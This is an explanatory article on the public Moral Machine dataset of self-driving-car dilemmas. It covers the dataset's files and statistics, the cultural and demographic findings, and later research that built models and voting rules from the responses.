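# The Moral Machine dataset: its public release by Edmond Awad and colleagues, and what others have done with it

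## What did Awad and colleagues release, and what is in the files?

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks them which of two groups the car should kill. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it on 23 June 2016. By 20 December 2017, about 2.3 million users from 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), published in the journal Nature, and made the data public.

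Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza of the MIT Media Lab built the platform and collected the data. Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon devised the research plan, and their paper on the social dilemma of autonomous vehicles appeared in Science on the day the site launched. The site was meant as a companion survey to that paper. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall that the site crashed after thirty minutes and that they could do nothing about it until their flight to a conference landed in Chicago. They had modelled the site on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. In early October 2016 it reached the front page of Reddit twice, and YouTube celebrities filmed themselves playing it.

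That October the team added an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and by March 2017 it had translated the site from English into nine more languages. All the data in the Nature paper come from the site's Judge mode. Visitors could also design their own crashes and browse other people's. From June 2017 they could answer three traditional trolley problems in a Classic mode, and those results appear in a separate paper, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*.

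### Thirteen crashes to a session

Visitors judge crashes in sessions of thirteen. Each crash, or scenario, involves two groups of one to five characters and has two possible outcomes. One group dies and the other lives, and which group dies depends on the outcome. The visitor clicks on the outcome they think the car should bring about. There are twenty types of character, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

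Twelve of the thirteen scenarios test six dimensions, two scenarios for each. Species scenarios set humans against an equal number of pets. Gender scenarios set each female character against her male counterpart, such as a female athlete against a male athlete, so the groups differ only in gender. Age and fitness scenarios follow the same principle with three levels each (child, adult and elderly person for age; athlete, ordinary adult and large person for fitness). Characters in social-value scenarios are less closely matched. Homeless people and criminals are at the bottom, ordinary adults in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top, and any higher character can face any lower one. Number scenarios set a group against the same group plus at least one extra member. The thirteenth scenario draws its characters at random.

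Three more attributes vary across all the scenarios: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether the choice is between two groups of pedestrians or between pedestrians and the car's passengers, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally, or with no signal. Awad and colleagues count 1,421,927 different line-ups of characters across the six dimensions. The three extra attributes multiply that by 18, giving about 26 million scenarios. Number scenarios make up more than four fifths of the line-ups and gender scenarios only 791, but respondents don't see this imbalance because everyone gets two scenarios of each kind per session.

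At the end of a session, the site showed visitors a summary of their choices beside the average of everyone else's. Visitors could start another session or quit one partway through, so the files include repeat sessions and unfinished ones.

### The release and where to find it

In the paper's data statement, Awad and colleagues offer the source data and code behind its figures and tables. They say the data, at the level of individuals and of countries, "can be used beyond replication to answer follow-up research questions". The statement names no standard licence, but later researchers have taken this sentence as permission. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), which put trolley dilemmas to AI language models in many languages, quotes it under the heading of licence. The release did not include the website's software, and *TrolleyMod v1.0* (2018), an open-source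 crash simulator, gives this as one reason for building a replacement.

The statement links to the data through goo.gl, a Google link-shortening service that the company has since partly shut down. In *We're updating our plans for goo.gl links* (2025), Google announced that after 25 August 2025 it would switch off only links that had shown no activity in late 2024. This link was printed in a widely read Nature paper, so it very probably had some clicks in those months and should still work. Readers can also find the files directly on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research materials, under the project code 3hvt2.

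The individual-level data come in three files with a common set of columns. Each file apparently corresponds to one of the three data sets that the paper compares. Each row describes one outcome and includes an anonymous user code and the country from which the user connected. The team worked out the country from the user's internet address, which it withheld. A much smaller file, CountriesChangePr.csv, gives the estimated strength of the nine preferences in each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents.

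The team also built the *Moral Machine Results Visualizer*, which lets readers compare the nine preferences of one or two countries with the world average without handling any files. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used its scores as a benchmark for language models and traced how they are calculated. The viewer ranks only 117 of the 130 countries and scales each preference so that the country with the weakest one gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. On sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00. Japanese respondents still preferred to save the larger group, but less strongly than respondents in any other ranked country, so a score of 0.00 does not mean they were indifferent to how many people died.

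### 1.3, 2.3 or 3 million people

Papers that use the data give different figures for how many people it covers, partly because the counts date from different times. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) published the first paper based on the data, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, while the site was still collecting responses. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters. The Nature paper's figure of 2.3 million people is the count at the cut-off in December 2017.

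The largest figure comes from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), which reports over 3 million unique respondents and over 30 million responses as of October 2017. The Nature paper counts 2.3 million people as of two months later. A cumulative total cannot fall, so the dates don't explain the difference. Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan co-wrote both papers, but neither paper explains it. Kim and colleagues' figures work out at about ten responses per respondent, less than a single full session, compared with about seventeen in the Nature paper, so they may have used a looser definition of a respondent.

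The figure of 2.3 million users is strictly a count of browsers, because the site had no log-in. It recognised returning users by browser fingerprint, the combination of technical features that distinguishes one browser from another. Someone who played on a phone and later on a laptop probably counts as two users, and a family sharing a computer may count as one.

Later papers repeat totals from earlier publications. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* repeats the figure of 3 million from Kim and colleagues. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* combines the early count of 1.3 million respondents with the later count of 233 countries and territories. It then keeps only the 51,122 users who answered all thirteen scenarios exactly once. The Nature paper counts 2.86 million completed sessions, so 51,122 must reflect the smaller study's own extract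 or filters and doesn't indicate the size of the release. The number to cite for the published data is 2.3 million.

### Two rows for one dilemma

The main file has 41 columns. Twenty of them count the characters of each type in an outcome, and the other 21 describe the scenario, the user and the decision. The team's explanation of the columns is easiest to find in a later deposit, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), which adopted the same format and reproduces the documentation with its worked example. A single scenario takes up two rows, one per outcome, tied together by a shared ResponseID. These are the columns that matter most in the example:

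| Column | First row | Second row | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseID | 2224g4ytARX4QT5rB | 2224g4ytARX4QT5rB | same scenario |
| Barrier | 1 | 0 | passengers / pedestrians |
| CrossingSignal | 0 | 1 | no signal applies / crossing on green |
| Intervention | 0 | 1 | die if the car stays / die if it swerves |
| NumberOfCharacters | 4 | 5 | size of the group |
| AttributeLevel | Less | More | smaller / larger group |
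| Saved | 1 | 0 | lived / died |

In one recorded scenario, a car carrying a baby, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat is heading towards a concrete barrier. Another baby, female athlete, female doctor and cat are on the crossing with a green light, along with a male athlete. If the car stays on course, the four passengers die, and if it swerves, the five pedestrians die. The user, who was in the United States and on the seventh scenario of the session, chose to swerve.

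On the website, users chose an outcome by clicking on a picture that used a skull to show who would die. The team reversed this for the release, so a 1 in the Saved column marks the characters who live. The Intervention column records which manoeuvre would kill the group in that row, not which one the user chose. The user made the car swerve if Saved is 0 in the row where Intervention is 1.

In the early months, the site did not store which of the six dimensions a scenario was meant to test. The team later wrote code to infer the type from the characters and stored the result in the column ScenarioType. The inference is sometimes wrong, because a random scenario can look like an age scenario, for example. The column ScenarioTypeStrict holds the type the site recorded, but it is empty for the early scenarios. For their own figures, Awad and colleagues required both columns to agree. This removes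 the wrongly inferred labels, but it also excludes the early scenarios from any analysis by type.

Some rows are also missing the other outcome of their dilemma, because the team filtered the data one outcome at a time before releasing it. The ResponseID of such a row occurs only once. Anyone who wants one row per dilemma has to match the pairs and drop the unpaired rows. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which fits a model of moral preferences to each country, does this and keeps the 137 countries with at least 1,000 complete scenarios. Its threshold and list of countries differ from the Nature paper's.

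Some of the labels can mislead. The column Man counts only ordinary adult men, not male doctors, athletes or executives. "Young" in an age scenario means "younger", so an ordinary adult is on the young side against an elderly person and on the old side against a child. The file's Social Value type is broader than the "social status" effect in the paper. To measure that effect, Awad and colleagues removed every scenario with a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal, which left a contrast between executives and homeless people. They found that keeping those scenarios gives a similar result.

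### From rows to nine numbers

Awad and colleagues condense these rows into nine average marginal component effects (AMCEs), a measure from conjoint analysis, in which survey researchers vary several features of an option at once to estimate the effect of each. The AMCE of being young is the probability that respondents spare a group when it is the younger one, minus the probability that they spare it when it is the older one, averaged over everything else in the scenario. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the attribute makes no difference on average. The team estimates it by regressing Saved on the attribute, with each row as an observation and standard errors that account for similarities among one person's answers. They also give more weight to the rarer kinds of crash, because the site showed crashes without signals more often than crashes with them.

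The number has a simple reading, thanks to a peculiarity of the design. In an age scenario a younger group always faces an older one, so whenever respondents spare one they sacrifice the other. Call the share of choices that spare the young p. The share that spares the old is then 1 − p, and

AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The published value for age is 0.49, so p is 1.49 / 2, or 0.745. After weighting, respondents spared the younger group in about 74.5% of choices and the older group in the rest. An even split would give an AMCE of zero, so 0.49 does not mean that about half of the choices favoured the young.

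The same conversion works for all nine effects, because the team computed each of them only from scenarios where the two opposites meet. Awad and colleagues print two of the global values as numbers, for age and for inaction, and plot the others in order of size, so the order sets limits for the rest:

| Respondents preferred to spare | over | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans | pets | above 0.49 | above 74.5% |
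| more characters | fewer characters | above 0.49 | above 74.5% |
| the young | the elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| pedestrians crossing legally | pedestrians crossing illegally | between 0.06 and 0.49 | 53% to 74.5% |
| people of higher status | people of lower status | between 0.06 and 0.49 | 53% to 74.5% |
| the fit | the large | between 0.06 and 0.49 | 53% to 74.5% |
| females | males | between 0.06 and 0.49 | 53% to 74.5% |
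| pedestrians | passengers | between 0.06 and 0.49 | 53% to 74.5% |
| those whom the car spares by staying on course | those whom it spares by swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The rule that opposites always meet inflates five of the effects (those for species, age, social status, fitness and gender) compared with a design in which characters of the same kind could also face each other. Suppose that half of the age scenarios had set young against young or old against old. In those, exactly half of the characters of either age survive whatever the respondent chooses. The survival rate of the young would fall from 74.5% to about 62%, that of the old would rise from 25.5% to about 38%, and the AMCE would drop to about 0.245, even though respondents' preferences were the same. The site added a few such scenarios late in the collection, but Awad and colleagues left them out of the main results. They expect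 that including them on equal terms would halve these five effects and enlarge those for law, passengers and inaction. The effect for number would keep its size because the new scenarios did not cover it. The ranking in the table therefore depends partly on the design, and an AMCE of 0.49 from the Moral Machine is not comparable with an AMCE of 0.49 from a survey that pairs its options freely.

The random scenarios also yield results for single characters, each compared with an ordinary adult man or woman standing alone. Replacing that adult with a girl raises the chance of being spared by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowers it by 0.16. Babies rank highest, and criminals rank below dogs but above cats. These figures are smaller than the 0.49 for age, but they measure something different, because the group on the other side can be almost anything.

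### Which rows to use

The release contains the full dataset and two smaller ones. The full set includes unfinished sessions and gives more weight to people who played repeatedly, some of whom had already seen a summary of their choices and may have changed their answers in response. One of the smaller sets keeps only each user's first completed session, so everyone in it contributes thirteen answers, all given before any feedback. But it leaves out people who gave up partway, and they may differ from those who finished.

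The third set, the survey subset, contains the sessions after which the user filled in the questionnaire. Any analysis by age, income or religion has to use it, and the people in it volunteered twice, first to play the game and then to answer the questions. It is also far smaller. The Nature paper's main text gives 492,921 people who completed the survey, while the reporting form attached to the paper gives 586,000 with demographic information. The lower number presumably excludes people who skipped some questions.

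Awad and colleagues estimated the nine AMCEs separately in all three sets. The sizes differ somewhat, but every effect keeps its direction and rank. The choice of set therefore hardly affects the worldwide averages, and the results can't be due to repeat players or to people changing their minds after the summary. The test compares only people who came to the site, most of them young, male and college-educated, so it can't show how people who never visited would answer.

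It also tests only worldwide averages, while many later users of the data want estimates for countries or individuals. The smallest country in the paper's analysis has 101 respondents, so the loss of unfinished and repeated sessions could noticeably change an estimate there. Individuals have even less data. A first completed session contains two scenarios designed to test age, so any estimate of how much one respondent favours the young depends on those two answers and any information about age in the other eleven.

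## What do the data show about cultures and demographic groups?

Awad and colleagues used the country and survey columns to see how much respondents agree. They computed the nine AMCEs separately for 130 countries and for groups such as men, women, and religious and non-religious people. The preferences point in the same direction almost everywhere, but their strength varies.

### Three clusters of countries

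To compare countries, the team first put the nine AMCEs on a common scale. For each AMCE, it subtracted the average across countries from each country's value and divided by the standard deviation, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average country. It then ran a hierarchical clustering using Ward's method. Every country starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups, until only one group remains. The resulting tree has three large branches.

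The Western cluster contains North America and many Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox countries in Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other East Asian countries, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, plus France and several places once under French rule.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status are weakest in Eastern countries and strongest in Southern ones. Southern countries also favour women and fit people more than the other clusters do, and have a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Western countries lean more towards letting the car stay on course. The clusters hardly differ in how strongly they prefer to spare pedestrians over passengers and people who are crossing legally.

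The scores that Ng and Kasneci took from the project's online viewer, which run from 0 for the weakest country to 1 for the strongest, give examples from each cluster:

| Preference for sparing | United States (Western) | Mexico (Southern) | China (Eastern) | Japan (Eastern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

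These positions are relative. In the team's plots, most countries have an AMCE for age between about 0.4 and 0.6, so respondents there spared the younger group in roughly 70% to 80% of choices.

The clusters' names fit their members only loosely. When Awad and colleagues divided the tree into nine groups, Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar were grouped with the United States and Britain, Brazil with Poland and Russia, and Turkey with Peru and Argentina. The team compared these groups with the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their residents' answers to surveys about values. Only about 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, though this was far higher than was typical across 1,000 random groupings.

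The choice of algorithm matters too. For small numbers of clusters, K-means scored better than Ward's method on one standard index of fit, and a different merging rule scored better on another. Language made little difference. When the team repeated the analysis without the answers of people who had opened the written description of a crash, the clusters barely changed, except among the countries with French links.

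Small samples are a bigger worry. The smallest country has 101 respondents, who made about 200 choices between young and old if each finished one session. An AMCE from 200 choices has a margin of error of about ±0.12, which is more than half the range that separates most countries. Chance could easily have put a very small country on the wrong branch, though not the United States, which has 448,125 respondents.

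### Cultural distance and Moral Machine distance

The team also tested whether countries with similar cultures give similar answers. To measure cultural similarity, it used a method by Muthukrishna and colleagues, who compare countries' answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They use the fixation index, a measure from population genetics of how much of the total diversity in two populations lies between them rather than within them.

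Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement. The calculation has three steps:

1. Diversity within a country is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. In the first country it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. In the second it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, also 0.48.
2. Total diversity is the same chance after pooling the two countries in equal parts. Half of the pooled population agrees, so it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50.
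3. The distance is the share of total diversity that the countries' own diversity leaves unexplained: (0.50 − 0.48) / 0.50 = 0.04.

The distance between two countries is 0 if their answers are identical and 1 if everyone in one country disagrees with everyone in the other. The published measure combines many questions, including some with more than two answers. Large differences in opinion can produce small distances because the distance grows with the square of the gap. If 75% of people in one country and 25% in the other agreed with a statement, the distance would be only 0.25, which is about the largest distance from the United States in the team's plot.

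Moral Machine distance is simpler. It treats a country's nine AMCEs as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance to those of the United States:

distance = √[(z₁ − u₁)² + (z₂ − u₂)² + … + (z₉ − u₉)²]

Here z₁ to z₉ are the country's values and u₁ to u₉ are the American ones. The published distances reach about 6, far more than differences between raw AMCEs could produce, so the values must be the standardised ones from the clustering. A country one standard deviation away from the United States on all nine preferences would have a distance of √9, or 3. Canada, Australia and Britain are among the closest countries, and Japan and Brunei are among the furthest.

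Across 72 countries, cultural distance from the United States and Moral Machine distance have a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean that both put the countries in the same order. Neighbouring countries might share both values and answers simply because they are close together, so the team ran a regression that also included geographic distance, and the link with culture held. In that regression, a country 0.15 further from the United States in culture is about 1.4 further in Moral Machine distance. Culture and geography together account for 18% of the variation in Moral Machine distance among 65 countries, so most of the variation has other sources, including noise in the small samples.

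The team found a rank correlation of 0.58 with genetic distance, which it used to estimate how long ago two populations separated. The measure uses genes that do not affect behaviour, so the result concerns shared history, not inherited morality.

### Individualism, law, inequality and women's health

Awad and colleagues then looked for features of countries that go with particular preferences. Their main rank correlations are these:

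| Feature of the country | Stronger preference for sparing | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| individualism | more people | 0.50 | 87 |
| individualism | the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| rule of law | people crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| income per person | people crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| income inequality | people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| women's health and survival | females | 0.29 | 104 |

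The individualism score comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose data largely describe employees of IBM. Awad and colleagues suggest that individualist cultures favour saving larger groups more strongly because they value each separate life, and that collectivist cultures favour the young less strongly because they teach respect for elders. But countries that strongly favour larger groups also tend to strongly favour the young (a correlation of 0.65), so a single underlying difference could produce the first two correlations, and they are not independent support for this explanation.

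Countries with stronger rule of law show a modestly stronger preference for sparing people who cross legally, by 3.4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the World Bank's rule-of-law index. The team suggests that people who often see rules broken and rarely see violations punished are more forgiving of jaywalkers.

The team offers two explanations for the correlation with inequality. People who live with large gaps between rich and poor may come to accept them, or egalitarian norms may shape both a country's economy and its citizens' answers. The team adds a third possibility in the paper's supplement, that wealthy people are overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries. In that case, the correlation would partly reflect who visited the website.

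Respondents in nearly all countries preferred to spare females, and the preference was stronger in countries that scored better on a measure of women's health and survival. This measure combines life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which is skewed where parents abort or kill girls.

The team reports that its main results hold in regressions that include several other national characteristics, and it makes no claim about causes. There is also less evidence than the number of countries suggests. Norway and Denmark share much of their history, religion and law, so they are not two independent tests of the effect of individualism. The team itself found that societies with common ancestry give similar answers, which makes this problem hard to dismiss.

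### Age, gender, religion and other personal traits

Awad and colleagues based their analysis of individuals on the 492,921 people who completed the survey. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), by other researchers, counts 463,675 users in the survey data, perhaps because it treats incomplete questionnaires differently.

The team ran a separate regression for each of the nine preferences. In the fitness regression, for example, the outcome was 1 if the respondent spared the fitter group and 0 if not. The predictors were the respondent's age, gender, income, political views, religiosity and whether they had been to college, along with other features of the crash. The effect of every personal trait was below 0.1, and the team concluded that such traits have "no sizable impact".

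The paper singles out two effects as the most notable: men are "0.06% less inclined to spare females", and one standard deviation of religiosity goes with a 0.09% greater inclination to spare humans. The percent signs are very probably a mistake. The outcome runs from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of 0.06 would mean 6 percentage points, whereas 0.06% would mean six choices in 10,000. Even with this many respondents, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 percentage points between men and women, so the team could not have detected a gap of 0.06%.

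If the gap between men and women is 6 points, it is not trivial. Gender scenarios always require a choice between females and males, so a 6-point gap in how often men and women spare females equals a gap of 0.12 in AMCE. That would be more than a third of the range from 0 to 0.3, where most countries' AMCEs for sparing females lie.

However, no trait reversed a preference. The team compared two contrasting groups on each trait, such as people earning under $10,000 and over $80,000 a year, or the least and most religious quarters. All nine AMCEs were positive in all twelve groups. Both men and women preferred to spare females, and both older and younger respondents preferred to spare the young.

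Awad and colleagues caution that traits overlap in the sample. Women are more likely to be young, for example, so a simple comparison of men and women partly compares age groups. The regressions therefore include all six traits at once. The team also cautions that people had just chosen who should die when they took the survey, which could have changed how they described themselves. The survey always came after the thirteen dilemmas because the team feared that questions at the start would bore visitors. They think the risk is low, but higher for politics and religion than for age or income.

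The team does not list country among the predictors in these regressions, and religious respondents are more likely to live in religious countries. The effect of religiosity may therefore include differences between countries as well as between individuals within them.

### Trolley problems in 42 countries

The website's Classic mode yielded a second public dataset. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* covers 70,000 people who answered three traditional dilemmas between June 2017 and March 2019, from countries with at least 200 such respondents. In each dilemma a runaway railway car is about to kill five people, and a bystander can save them at the cost of one life:

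- In Switch, the bystander diverts the car to a side track, where it kills one person.
- In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the car.
- In Footbridge, the bystander pushes a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

In the average country, 81% of respondents accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Acceptance rates followed this order in all 42 countries. Among countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop was similar, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied widely. Awad and colleagues conclude that the order comes from basic features of human thinking and that culture affects how acceptable each sacrifice is.

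Comparing the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the difference between Western and Eastern countries in willingness to sacrifice one person. Earlier studies often made this comparison and found Americans more willing. The new data show the same difference, but they also show that the United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones.

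The team tried to explain the variation by relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Earlier experiments had found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. That distrust should do more harm where friends are hard to replace, so fewer people there should endorse the sacrifice. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with acceptance at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. These correlations were mostly due to the Asian countries. Among those countries alone, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95, but judging by the reported significance levels, there were only six of them.

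Outside researchers have challenged this result more directly than any other. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2020) reanalysed the Classic data with a different statistical model and included countries with fewer than 200 respondents. Relational mobility then predicted acceptance more strongly in Footbridge but no longer predicted it in Switch or Loop. In *Reply to Claessens et al.* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that this may be right. The experiments they know of that found distrust all included Footbridge or a similar dilemma, and two studies that used only Switch found no such distrust, though both had only North American participants. If the reanalysis is correct, some other feature of countries must explain the differences in Switch and Loop, and nobody has identified it.

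*Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (2022), which uses other data, found no clear relationship between relational mobility and how justifiable people consider benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating or bribery. These are selfish acts, so the finding doesn't contradict the result for Footbridge, but it doesn't support extending the theory to morality in general.

### A new trolley study in 45 countries

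Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, collected new data from 27,502 people. They grouped countries as Eastern, Southern and Western and asked participants to rate sacrifices from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). They aimed to test two features that differ between trolley problems: whether the victim's death is the means of saving the others, and whether the killer must use personal force, such as a push.

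Personal force lowered the ratings in all three clusters, by 0.85 points in the Eastern, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. Ratings were also lower in all three when the victim's death was the means of rescue. Both effects fit the order in the Classic data, because in Loop the victim's death is a means, and Footbridge adds the push. Two separately recruited samples therefore support the claim that people in very different cultures respond to the same features of a dilemma.

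Bago and colleagues also expected the two features to reinforce each other, and to do so more strongly in collectivist countries. They found strong evidence of the reinforcement in the Western cluster, but inconclusive evidence in the Eastern cluster and mixed evidence in the Southern. They found no strong link with collectivism. Lack of data may be the reason. The main analysis excluded 80.6% of participants, many because they already knew such dilemmas. That left 323 people in the Eastern cluster for the main test, when the plan had called for 1,800. In an unplanned analysis that excluded nobody, they found moderate evidence that the reinforcement is stronger with more collectivism. This evidence was for a country's collectivism in a set of dilemmas about a speedboat, and for one measure of a person's own collectivism in the trolley dilemmas.

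These results also do not refute the correlation in the Moral Machine data between individualism and preferring to spare more people. Preferring to spare the larger of two groups in a car crash is different from being willing to kill one person to save five, and a country's culture could affect one without affecting the other.

### Few outside checks on the crash data

The clusters, country correlations and demographic regressions have had less scrutiny than the trolley results. Although the files are public, no outside team appears, as of late 2026, to have published a reanalysis of these analyses comparable to the one by Claessens and colleagues. A reanalysis could raise the minimum number of respondents per country, account for countries' shared histories, or separate the effect of a person's religion from that of their country.

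Studies with new data offer only partial checks. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022) surveyed people in Britain and Japan and found that the Japanese had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians. The paper describes this as consistent with the Moral Machine's contrast between Western and Eastern countries. But the preference for pedestrians is one of two that Awad and colleagues found to be similar across the clusters. Japan may still differ from Britain on it, and comparing the two countries' AMCEs would be the proper test.

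## What have other researchers built with the data?

Few other researchers have rechecked the crash results, but many have used the data for their own work. Some have built models that predict the choices people make. Others have turned people's answers into a decision rule for cars or compared them with the answers of AI language models.

### Finding what a simple model misses

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used a neural network to improve a short, readable formula for moral choices. They worked with 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. A neural network can pick up patterns that such a formula misses, including ones nobody thought to look for, but its thousands of parameters don't explain them.

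Their simple model gives each type of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It then subtracts a penalty if saving that side requires a swerve, and another if the people on it are crossing illegally. The totals determine the chance that a respondent spares the group on the left:

P(left) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 for the left gives 73%.

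Researchers usually improve such a model by examining the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from the recorded answers. In a very large dataset, bad data causes many of those gaps. In the worst case, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 respondents, 99.4% chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, but 649 independent answers could not produce it by chance. A recording fault or many answers from one source is a more likely explanation.

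They therefore compare the simple model with a neural network's predictions and not with the raw answers:

1. Train a network on the same decisions.
2. Fit the simple model and list the dilemmas where the two disagree most.
3. Work out what those dilemmas have in common and add it to the simple model as a feature.
4. Repeat until the simple model predicts about as well as the network.

They call this scientific regret minimization, because it targets only errors that a better model shows to be avoidable. The method works only if the network's predictions are closer to people's real tendencies than the raw answers are, which takes a lot of data. In an earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths found that the network overtook the simple models only at around 100,000 decisions.

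The earlier version also has the clearest example of a missing feature. A car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. Respondents saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%. The simple model predicted 41.1% because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the woman's higher value. It needed a separate rule that humans are saved before animals, whatever the signal or the lane.

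The next gap pointed to a similar rule in favour of the young. Both rules match contrasts that Awad's team had built into the scenarios without telling respondents, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four (gender, fitness, status and number). Later rounds added rules for doctors and pregnant women, finer age steps, and combinations of these features with signals and swerving. Accuracy on unseen decisions rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, level with the network. Little further improvement was possible, since even predicting the actual majority choice in every dilemma is right only 80.4% of the time.

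The small gain in accuracy matters less than three patterns the method turned up, which Agrawal and colleagues then tested on new participants in preregistered experiments:

- People were 11% to 28% less likely to save a criminal from being killed in place of a dog than to save other humans.
- Crossing illegally counted less against a child alone than against a child with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none.
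- Where there was no signal, people treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally. They gave a woman or an athlete more benefit of the doubt. All eight predictions held.

Because the participants were new, these patterns can't be quirks of the original data. The explanations for them are more speculative. Agrawal and colleagues suggest, for instance, that people excuse children because children don't know they are breaking the law, but the experiments did not test this directly.

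### Scoring respondents against ethical theories

*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, the 2023 study of 51,122 users, turns six ethical principles from philosophy into rules. It scores each respondent on each rule by the percentage of their choices that clearly fit it. Three rules are utilitarian: save the most lives of any kind, the most human lives, or the most years of human life. The other three are deontological (based on duties and rights). Two put pedestrians before passengers, and one of these also forbids swerving when that priority doesn't decide the case. The third protects people who are crossing legally.

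To count years of life, the study makes the bold assumption that every child is 10, every adult 35 and every senior 60, and that all of them would live to 85. Saving one child then counts as 75 years, as much as saving three seniors. The scores also overlap. Saving four adults instead of two raises all three utilitarian scores. Someone who makes that choice may simply like saving more people, so a high score doesn't mean that the respondent holds the theory.

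The study then uses the average scores to fill an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates, each representing one principle, and compares ways for them to vote. Under Borda voting, delegates can give an option 1, 0 or −1 points, so a delegate whose principle does not apply to a dilemma can stay neutral. This worked well on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas and depended heavily on the study's wording of the principles.

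### Sivill's statistical cautions

Statistical assumptions can shape such results as much as philosophical ones. Kim and colleagues' model, one of the first built on the data, infers how much weight each person gives to features such as youth. Because each person gives only a few answers, the model assumes that individuals' weights follow a bell curve around their group's norm, and it uses the group's data to help estimate each person's weights. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Torty Sivill questions the assumption that moral views cluster so neatly.

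Sivill rebuilt the model using data from a German virtual-reality study that 201 people completed, instead of the Moral Machine data, out of concern that people playing an online game might be bored or not serious. Loosening the assumptions about how much people differ improved the predictions. Adding each participant's stated moral principles raised accuracy from about 82% to 85.5%, though the result varied a lot between parts of the data.

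These figures are a reason for caution mainly with claims about individuals, and they don't show that Kim and colleagues' results for the Moral Machine are wrong. Data from millions of respondents can correct a poor assumption about the group as a whole, but a single respondent's thirteen answers can do much less to correct one about that person.

### A voting system for cars

Noothigattu and colleagues, Awad among them, wanted to use the answers to make decisions. Because nobody can give a car a complete set of agreed ethical principles, they proposed modeling each person's values and letting the models vote instead. The vote would apply only when every technical way of avoiding a crash had failed and the law did not settle the choice.

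They describe each outcome by 23 features: the count of each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter has a list of weights, β, one per feature. The chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where β · (x − z) is the weighted difference between the outcomes, and Φ, the normal curve's cumulative function, turns it into a probability. The team estimated β for all 1,303,778 voters, then averaged the lists into one. Faced with a dilemma, the system scores each outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

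Different voting rules often produce different winners, so the choice of rule is normally contentious. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in a model of this kind, the outcome with the highest score is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats voters and options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, so a car could choose the highest-scoring outcome without having to poll a million models in a split second.

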